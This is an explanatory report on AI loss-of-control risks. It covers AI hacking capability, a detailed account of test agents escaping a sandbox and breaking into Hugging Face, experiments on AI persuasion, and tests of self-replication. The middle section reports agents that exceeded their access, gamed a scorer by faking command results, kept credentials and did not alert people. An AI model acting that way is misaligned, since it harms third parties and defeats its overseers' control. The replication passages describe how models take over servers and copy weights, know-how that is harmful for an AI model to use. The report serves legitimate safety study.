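Breaking into a network does not give an intruder lasting control, because the owner can disconnect machines, change passwords and restore the system from backups. To keep its access, the intruder has to evade detection, the skill on which Irregular found almost no progress. To make money, it needs someone to buy the stolen data or pay a ransom, and it has to move the proceeds where banks and police can't reach them. Breaking in also doesn't give the intruder legitimacy. Someone with a minister's stolen password can send an order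 in the minister's name, but officials will stop obeying once they learn of the theft.

An attacker can still do serious harm in a short time. After an AI-assisted attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late 2026, claimants could not reach many of its online benefit systems even on the fifth day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The government had not said who was responsible.

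For now, developers can limit who uses their most capable models for hacking. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, and the version it released more widely refuses many requests to use them. These limits won't work for long if anyone can download an equally capable model. In mid-2026 AISI found that a leading open-weight model trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's ability during 2027.

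### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and fix them first. When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, it gave selected organisations early access and up to $100 million in credits to secure their software. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, reports an increase of over 1,000% in some critical software.

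It is uncertain how much of this is due to a better model, because the organisations also spent much more on looking for flaws. Mythos Preview found just one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI scanners had already checked. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the new model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This makes Mythos Preview look less remarkable, but it also suggests that repeated checks can remove most of the flaws that current models can find, which is good for defenders.

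However, defenders have to be very thorough before they are much safer. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one. If the defenders have already fixed 90 of them, the attacker still has about a 65% chance of finding at least one open flaw. If they have fixed 99, the chance falls to 10%. This calculation assumes that the two sides' searches are independent. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws and whoever searches first will have the advantage, which is a good reason to give defenders access before everyone else.

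Defenders can also let a model see the inside of their systems, which an outside attacker would have to break into. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute used models to look for mistakes in its own cloud set-up. But somebody must then correct the mistakes. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to take old systems offline if they can't be scanned, patched or monitored. A large software company may manage that, but a small hospital that depends on an old machine may not be able to switch it off.

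Mythos Preview's clearest advance is in exploit development. This shortens the time attackers need to turn a published flaw into an attack, which makes slow repairs more dangerous. It also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and helps staff decide what to fix first. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidise access for defenders, including utilities, community banks and local governments, which should help organisations that couldn't otherwise afford much testing.

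The balance between attack and defence will probably vary greatly by target. Companies that write and maintain important software can use AI to remove flaws before attackers find them, while organisations with old systems and few security staff are likely to become easier to attack. An AI system could therefore break into many organisations without having anything close to Bostrom's hacking superpower, which would require it to outmatch the best defenders as well.

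## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the AI model repository Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it. The case is evidence of what AI agents can do to a real company, whereas AISI's tests used simulated networks. It is also evidence of how these agents used access that nobody meant them to have.

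Most of the detail comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes an outside inquiry by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI chose which dates the three could study and could remove confidential material from their report.

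### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI switched off its usual blocks on hacking to measure the most the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. However, they could all fetch software from the same internal store.

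ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks have no honest solution, because the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

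About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. When OpenAI first took responsibility in July, it described the research model as pre-release and even more capable than Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The August report calls it a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

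### Warning signs

The trouble began two months earlier, during training, when an agent couldn't get a file it needed. On 12 May it left a note in the software store asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had also found a way onto the internet, and around that time one of OpenAI's teams noticed both the notes and the internet access.

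In late June agents gained administrator control of the store. A security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store to exchange messages, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. OpenAI also fixed the flaw that had given the agents control, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

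Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, but says the leaders who handled the July crash did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. If so, the crucial information was inside the company about six weeks before the break-in but didn't reach the people who needed it.

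### From a message board to an attack

On 8 July the agents got back onto the internet and set up new message boards. Within six hours of the first message on the main board, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task.

They could have stopped there, because OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those flags. But some agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI's scorer did not make.

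On 9 July one agent with an unusually large computing budget began assigning work to others. While it was active, it issued about 10% of all the assignments on the board. On 10 July another agent found 14 working login credentials of Hugging Face users on the public internet and shared them. Early on 11 July the agents got a Hugging Face server to reveal confidential data, and that afternoon they ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level control in several groups of servers.

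About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, and most of them never found the board, so the fact that they didn't join the attack doesn't show that they would have refused. The agents that did find the board were usually already looking for a way to cheat.

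The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging. The damage to customers seems to have been small. According to Hugging Face's technical account, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently related to hacking tests.

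### Discovery and containment

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company spotted the intrusion with the help of AI, which it uses to pick out real threats from routine security alerts. It then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days. The attackers were running without safeguards, but the first commercial models that Hugging Face tried refused to help with the analysis, because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. This slowed the company down, and it switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run.

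By then the attack had lost most of its strength. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know the cause, but they think some outside process probably killed the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, still without knowing whose AI was responsible.

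OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents inside its research systems. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

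Containing the agents took several more days. On 20 July OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Even a company that builds the agents and owns the computers can have trouble finding everything it needs to switch off.

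### The agents' capability profile

The agents were best at hacking. They found previously unknown flaws in both the software store and Hugging Face's systems, and combined them quickly. OpenAI describes the production systems the agents broke into as hardened. That may overstate how difficult the break-in was, because the agents began with working credentials, and Hugging Face's business requires it to process files that strangers upload. The case is good evidence that AI agents can break into a modern technology company, but weaker evidence that they could break into a bank or an intelligence agency.

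They also organised themselves surprisingly well. They divided up the work, set up mailboxes and adopted rules that let an agent veto another's plan or ask it to wait. After an agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

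Karnofsky's argument about a large population of AI workers depends partly on whether copies of a model would act together. These copies did, even though they had separate tasks and OpenAI had not asked them to cooperate. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents taking the group's results without contributing.

But the agents' judgement was poor. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it could not tell the others its score. Hundreds of agents worked for days without discovering that the flags they already had would pass. This fits the earlier point that copies of one model tend to share their mistakes.

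Most of the agents' attempts at deception targeted the scorer. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain faked command results. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests of this method, but warn that more sophisticated fakes would have been harder to spot. The agents rarely wrote about hiding from people, although some gave malicious changes at Hugging Face harmless-sounding descriptions.

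Two of the abilities that Bengio and colleagues list for active loss of control hardly mattered. The agents persuaded one another to do things, but they made little attempt to influence people. When one suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. The agents also didn't need to copy themselves, because OpenAI had already started so many of them.

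### Access and power

OpenAI had given each agent a fairly narrow set of resources, and the agents used them to gain much more:

| What the agents could reach | How they got it | What it let them do | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sandbox, the software store and computing time | OpenAI provided it | Work on the test, in some cases for days | Until the run ended |
| One another | They turned the shared store into a message board | Pool discoveries and assign work | 8–20 July |
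| The internet | They broke out | Search for information and attack other systems | 8–20 July |
| Hugging Face's internal systems | They broke in | Run code, take credentials and copy private data | 11–13 July |
| An OpenAI research cluster | They broke in | Control machines and read 956 stored secrets | Less than a day, from 19 July |

skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's estimate that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. During that time they had a lot of control over computers and a large supply of labour, in the form of other agents. They had no money of their own and no authority that people would obey.

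The agents' power was also fragile, because it depended on computing that OpenAI supplied and paid for. Whoever or whatever stopped so many runs on 12 July removed at once most of the agents carrying out the attack, along with all the leading coordinators. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack at that point.

Some of the power the agents gained outlasted them. On 19 July, after the earlier runs had been stopped, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the store. They used these to regain administrator control without having to repeat the earlier agents' work, then took over the research cluster. To end an AI agent's power, defenders have to stop the agent and also find whatever it has left behind for others to use.

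The agents' habits may also have spread through training. OpenAI found cases in which agents earned rewards after they cheated by probing the systems around them, which would encourage the model to do so again. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, as did serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents. This is a crude form of influence over later AI systems, and it required no planning by the agents because training reinforced whatever earned a high score.

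### Did the agents want lasting power?

Some of the agents' actions would have helped them keep control. They created administrator accounts and set up a way to keep sending commands to Hugging Face's servers. They also collected far more credentials than any one task required. Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It found that 66 showed a broader interest in getting shared infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued whatever might be useful to the group.

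But almost all of them connected the attack to the test. Of the same 100 agents, 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The agent that had assigned much of the earlier work seemed to lose interest in the attack after others failed to find a link between Hugging Face's systems and the test. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents wrote that their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait.

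The agents also showed little concern for their own survival. One was told by another to go ahead with an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", and it agreed, though the experiment would probably ruin its chance of completing its task. Another tried a procedure that might crash its run and never reported back, and the others warned against repeating it. An agent that wanted power for itself would have had good reason to refuse both experiments, which makes a long-term plan by individual agents unlikely. The evidence doesn't rule out a collective that wanted power, because an agent that cared about the group might still accept the risks.

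The agents most likely wanted access because it might help them pass the test, but that motive could still lead them to keep seeking power. Someone who needs a password for one job can stop collecting passwords when the job is done. But many of these agents could not do their job honestly and believed that their dishonest answers would fail, so they never had enough access to stop.

An agent finally completed a hacking challenge at 17:34 on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test runs three minutes later. That was too soon to learn whether agents would give up their access after succeeding, or what else they would have done with more time.

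The numbers also make the evidence on motives seem stronger than it is. Wijk and colleagues had too many long transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, which could make that agent's motives look better than they were. They stopped their inquiry at 13 July and did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything more harmful under other circumstances.

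### By-product or loss of control?

OpenAI says the actions were unintended and "a byproduct" of trying to solve the test. That probably describes the motive correctly. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

OpenAI had told the agents to use only the intended flaw, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One gave this reason for carrying on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the others did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting people to what was going on, but none of them did.

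This supports Yoshua Bengio's claim, made for the UN's scientific panel, that all three of the panel's conditions for losing control were present. The disputed condition is that the agents had a misaligned goal. Their goal meets the panel's definition of misaligned because they violated their instructions and broke into another company to get a high score, though seeking a high score is not sinister in itself.

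Stuart Russell calls the case a significant loss of control. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, since it did not know what they were doing and so could not stop them. But people regained control within days at Hugging Face and within weeks at OpenAI. The break-in looks like a deviation, the mildest of the three degrees of loss of control that Stix and colleagues proposed. It does not meet the stricter definition that Bengio and colleagues use, so whether it counts as a loss of control depends mostly on the definition.

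A more important disagreement is about how likely a similar incident is in future. OpenAI calls this one an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The July attack was unusually large, but the behaviour behind it wasn't rare. Agents had been improvising message boards since May, and a different model broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Wijk and colleagues note reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents. Anthropic's models also breached three organisations during tests in 2026.

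OpenAI also points out that the test left out safeguards its ordinary products have. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its models in normal use could cut their tendency to attack nearby systems more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring for customers, but less so for research, where companies switch safeguards off to see what a model can do. A hundredfold cut would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and it took only one agent to find the credentials that the others used. However, seven agents might never have found one another, and could not have done nearly as much work.

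OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects that many other models, including ones that anyone can download, will soon have comparable abilities. An attacker could then deliberately remove a model's safeguards and direct its agents at a chosen victim. The agents in July wasted much of their effort on a misunderstanding about a test. A criminal would have given them a clearer goal, and some of those 700 agents might have looked for things to sell.

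The break-in also raised the question of who is responsible. Hugging Face reported it to the police before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier, a security expert, asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under US computer fraud law. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 after an experiment went wrong. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris released his program deliberately, while OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet.

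Schneier also suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. For five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, the public knew that an AI system had carried it out but not whose it was. OpenAI then came forward, and Hugging Face accepted its explanation. A government that discovered a rival country's agents in its networks would have less reason to believe the agents were only trying to pass a test.

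## AI against expert human persuaders

The agents that broke into Hugging Face made little attempt to influence people, but AI models can be very good at it. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models changed people's minds in text conversations more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did.

### The contests

The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

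A persuader's effect is the difference in average agreement between the people they talked to and the control group, in points on the scale. An effect of 10 points therefore doesn't mean 10% of people switched sides.

The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their effect was about 13 to 14 points, ahead of every group of people:

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
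|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

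For the coaching, 43 debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how well each of their earlier conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

No individual did better than the AI either. The best person in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The models were therefore superhuman at this task under these rules, but still far short of Bostrom's social manipulation superpower.

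### Why the AI won

The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

Slowing the AI down also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Groups that made more claims persuaded people more, but with diminishing returns. Roughly tripling the claims raised the AI's effect from about 9.7 to 13.9 points. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, each doubling adds about 2.6 points.

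The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made fewer than five afterwards. Yet they did as well as the slowed AI, which made 12, so they seem to have got more out of each claim. They were also held back by the rules, since nobody could paste in text and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers might close some of the gap.

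The same research group had already studied what makes AI persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of similar size but with different post-training | 3.5 |
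| Picking the most promising of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.6 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

Researchers used post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, to make a small open model about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change the listener's mind most, and used its predictions to pick each reply. Companies with the largest models therefore can't expect to keep this persuasive ability to themselves.

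In these experiments, the models' arguments became only slightly more persuasive when tailored to each person, which is surprising given how often people worry that AI will exploit what it knows about them. Using plenty of facts helped far more.

Many of those facts were wrong. About 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the set-ups that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be the most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But telling one model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims, so a rule against lying would not remove most of this power. The 2026 contests fit that view, since some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

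### From opinions to actions

The fourth experiment in the 2026 contests measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 17.2 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence, so the AI's effect was nearly three times as large. Hackenburg and colleagues revised the figures in November 2026 to 21.3 and 6.6 pence, a ratio of more than three. The ratio is imprecise because the original 95% confidence interval for the canvassers ran from 0 to 12.8 pence. The evidence that the AI raised more money is much stronger than the evidence that it raised three times as much.

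AI can also persuade people to sign petitions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models discuss real petitions with 14,779 British adults. The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

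The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, arguing from facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two effects, but they could have missed a moderate one because they compared only 15 combinations of model and method in one study and eight strategies in the other.

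Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. An AI system may therefore be most effective at getting people to act if it targets those who already sympathise.

### What the experiments leave open

Most of the change in opinion fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. The human persuaders' effects had also faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. These results don't show what happens when someone talks to the same AI every day for a year.

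Participants also had little at stake. Someone who would hate to retire later could agree in a survey that the pension age should rise, because agreeing wouldn't change when they retired. The AI's lead was larger among people who began by disagreeing, which shows that it could move opponents. It doesn't show that the AI could persuade people with a lot to lose, such as a landlord asked to support rent controls or a general asked to surrender.

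The participants were paid to take part, and each heard only one side. In an election, people also hear from the other side, friends and newspapers. They may also trust someone they know more than a stranger who replies quickly in text, and canvassers usually have the advantage of being heard or seen.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence on persuasion "weakly plausible", though it assessed only systems available up to mid-2025.

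### Small shifts in many opinions

An AI system could use persuasion to shift many opinions slightly, to recruit a few people to act for it, or to steer decision-makers who already rely on it. The experiments provide direct evidence only for the first use, and mostly for short-lived changes.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, argued that AI-driven changes in persuasion could matter long before AI was superhuman in general. Persuasion doesn't require general intelligence, and language models were already improving quickly. A tool could also learn from millions of conversations, while past propagandists got slow and unreliable feedback.

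He thought even small improvements could be important, and gave the example of a tool that makes a message spread 10% better. If that advantage applied at every step as people passed the message on, its audience after 20 steps would be nearly seven times as large. Real messages run out of new readers and compete with other messages, so the gain would usually be smaller.

Kokotajlo expected gradual progress, better defences and a modest decline in how well society reasons. He worried that this decline would make people worse at noticing and solving every other problem, including the dangers of AI. He also expected political and religious movements to use persuasion tools on their own members, which would make the members' beliefs harder to change. All of this could happen without any AI system having goals of its own.

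The experiments support part of his argument. AI surpassed expert persuaders while it was still weak at many other things, and training on past conversations made models more persuasive. But he also imagined tools that find the right approach for each kind of person, and personalisation has made AI only slightly more persuasive so far.

Sceptics can reply that the average effect on a population would be tiny. Suppose a campaign gets 5% of a country's 40 million voters to have a long conversation with an AI, and 2% of those people change their vote. The campaign gains 40,000 votes, or 0.1% of the total, which would decide only a very close election. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that the number of people who see a message varies much more than how persuasive it is.

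The reply is strong against a campaign that has to find an audience, but weaker against a company that already has one. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. These people return by choice, so the company doesn't have to pay them to listen. Few of them want to debate pensions, but many ask questions whose answers could favor one side. If both sides of a political contest used the same company's models, the company could also gain power by deciding which positions the models would argue for.

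An obvious slant in a public chatbot would be risky, because anyone can ask it the same question many times and publish the answers. A slight slant on an obscure question would be harder to spot but would also have less effect.

### Recruiting a few people

Average effects are a poor guide to recruitment, because an AI system that needs ten helpers can fail with nearly everyone it talks to and still succeed. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post, argues that an AI could back many human proxies at once and concentrate on those who make progress. It points to dictators who rose to power by their own efforts, and to people who have damaged their lives after becoming absorbed in conversations with chatbots.

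Neither example shows that an AI can recruit people on purpose. The dictators, like Kokotajlo's conquistadors, were selected for their success, and most people with such ambitions fail. The harm to some chatbot users suggests that a few people are far more susceptible than average, but someone harmed in this way may not be a reliable accomplice.

The closest experimental evidence comes from the petitions, where the AI mobilised people who already agreed with the cause. Signing a petition is legal and takes a minute. Nobody has shown that an AI can talk people into sustained, demanding or criminal work for it at a useful rate.

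An AI that recruits widely also risks exposure. Suppose it approaches a million people, and ten of them, or one in 100,000, agree to help with something illegal. If one in 1,000 of the others reports the approach, the authorities receive about 1,000 reports. The AI would do much better if it could first identify likely sympathisers, or if it asked for things that seemed harmless.

In the post, a friend of the author objects more broadly that society adapts and pushes back, unlike a computer with an unpatched flaw. This is a good reason to doubt that one trick would keep working, but adaptation offers less protection against recruiters who need to succeed only briefly.

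### Steering people who already rely on it

An AI adviser has several advantages that the persuaders in the experiments lacked. The decision-maker has chosen to consult it, comes back often and may have learned to trust it. It can also influence which facts reach that person. Since models persuade well with large amounts of information, an adviser could push someone towards a decision using only true facts, by leaving out those that support the other side.

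Hackenburg and colleagues mention a particularly worrying case, in which a misaligned AI persuades its auditors. Companies that use AI agents for research face this risk because their staff already rely on software to check much of what the agents do. Persuading one reviewer to approve a weak safety test could matter more than changing a million people's opinions on a political issue.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that the heads of AI companies would be unusually easy for AI to persuade, because they expect good things from AI and are biased towards their own products. This is speculation, and they may instead be unusually hard to persuade, because they have colleagues and rivals who would challenge a strange decision, and they know more than most people about how models can mislead.

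None of these experiments tested an adviser that was trying to steer someone with real responsibility. Officials rely on AI advice in some decisions, but that alone is not evidence of persuasion. They may follow the advice because it is usually right or because checking it takes too long.

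## AI systems that copy and fund themselves

The agents that broke into Hugging Face lost most of their strength when their runs on OpenAI's computers stopped. An AI system that rented its own computers, paid for them from its own earnings and kept copies in several places would not have this weakness. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define such a system by four properties:

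- It works without real-time human oversight.
- It acquires and spends enough money or other resources to keep itself running.
- It can move or copy itself, so no single company or government can easily shut it down.
- It changes its methods when its circumstances change.

None of these requires superhuman skill. A mediocre freelance programmer can earn money, rent a server and restore a backup. But the system has to do all of this for months, and one failure can undo the rest. A system that is good at hacking but can't keep a server running would be lost at the first crash, and one that can copy itself but earns nothing would have to steal its computing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, active loss of control in general would likewise require several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. In February 2026, the report judged this beyond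 the systems of the time.

METR named the danger "rogue replication" in 2024. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, describe METR's threat model as one of autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Qu and colleagues divide the route to such an agent into four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
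|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computers that a person provides | The person switches it off |
| 2. Self-funding | Earn at least as much as it spends | The host closes the one account or machine it runs on |
| 3. Replicating | Start new copies faster than others remove them | Defenders remove copies faster than it makes them |
| 4. Adaptive | Also change its strategies and code as defences change | Defenders keep up with the changes as well |

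Partial versions of such systems already exist. Truth Terminal, a chatbot, manages its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet. But Qu and colleagues note that most of these systems have only one source of income, usually issuing novelty cryptocurrencies, so one change in a platform's rules could ruin them.

A person might release an ownerless system on purpose, for profit, crime or as an experiment, or an AI system might escape and start copying itself. Deliberate release is easier, because the person can choose a model that anyone can download and give it starting money. There is little evidence that models would escape and copy themselves unprompted. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests up to 2025. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents indicating that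 it would be retrained to obey harmful requests, but in only 0.5% of trials without those documents.

### Tests of the separate skills

RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, tests the parts of replication one at a time. It has 20 families of tasks in four domains: obtaining computing power and money, obtaining a model's weights, installing a copy on a new computer, and keeping access to that computer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, according to Air and colleagues. A task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a model with only a 7% chance on each independent attempt would reach 50%.

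AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the tasks over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at simplified versions of the early steps (obtaining computing power and money) and struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running.

AISI thought that these models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect RepliBench score wouldn't show that a model could copy itself, or that it would try. Uuk and colleagues reviewed evidence on models up to mid-2025 and found only two relevant studies of replication,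 whose findings conflicted.

### Copying from end to end

By 2026 researchers had tested the steps together. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working copy on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes the weights, the application code and the software needed to run them. Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research tested self-replication on their own servers, telling agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working model there.

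Their results for three versions of Claude Opus show which ability was missing. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Stage reached | Opus 4 (May 2025), 36 runs | Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025), 37 runs | Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026), 36 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took full control of the server | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the weights to it | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the copied model | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Copied model answered requests | 2 | 6 | 29 |

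Opus 4 broke in every time but almost always failed at a later stage. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its runs, mainly because it was better at installing and running software. This fits AISI's finding that the late stages were the hard ones in 2025, and suggests they have since become easier.

Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B, a model anyone can download, rather than a copy of itself, because Anthropic keeps Opus's weights private. A closed model that did this outside a test would install a system weaker than itself.

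The small open model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, it started from a single instruction and spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next server. Qwen3.5-122B, a larger open model, was less reliable. Excluding refusals, it succeeded in 19% of runs on the first server, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At a 9% success rate, a copy would need about 11 attempts on average to make one new copy.

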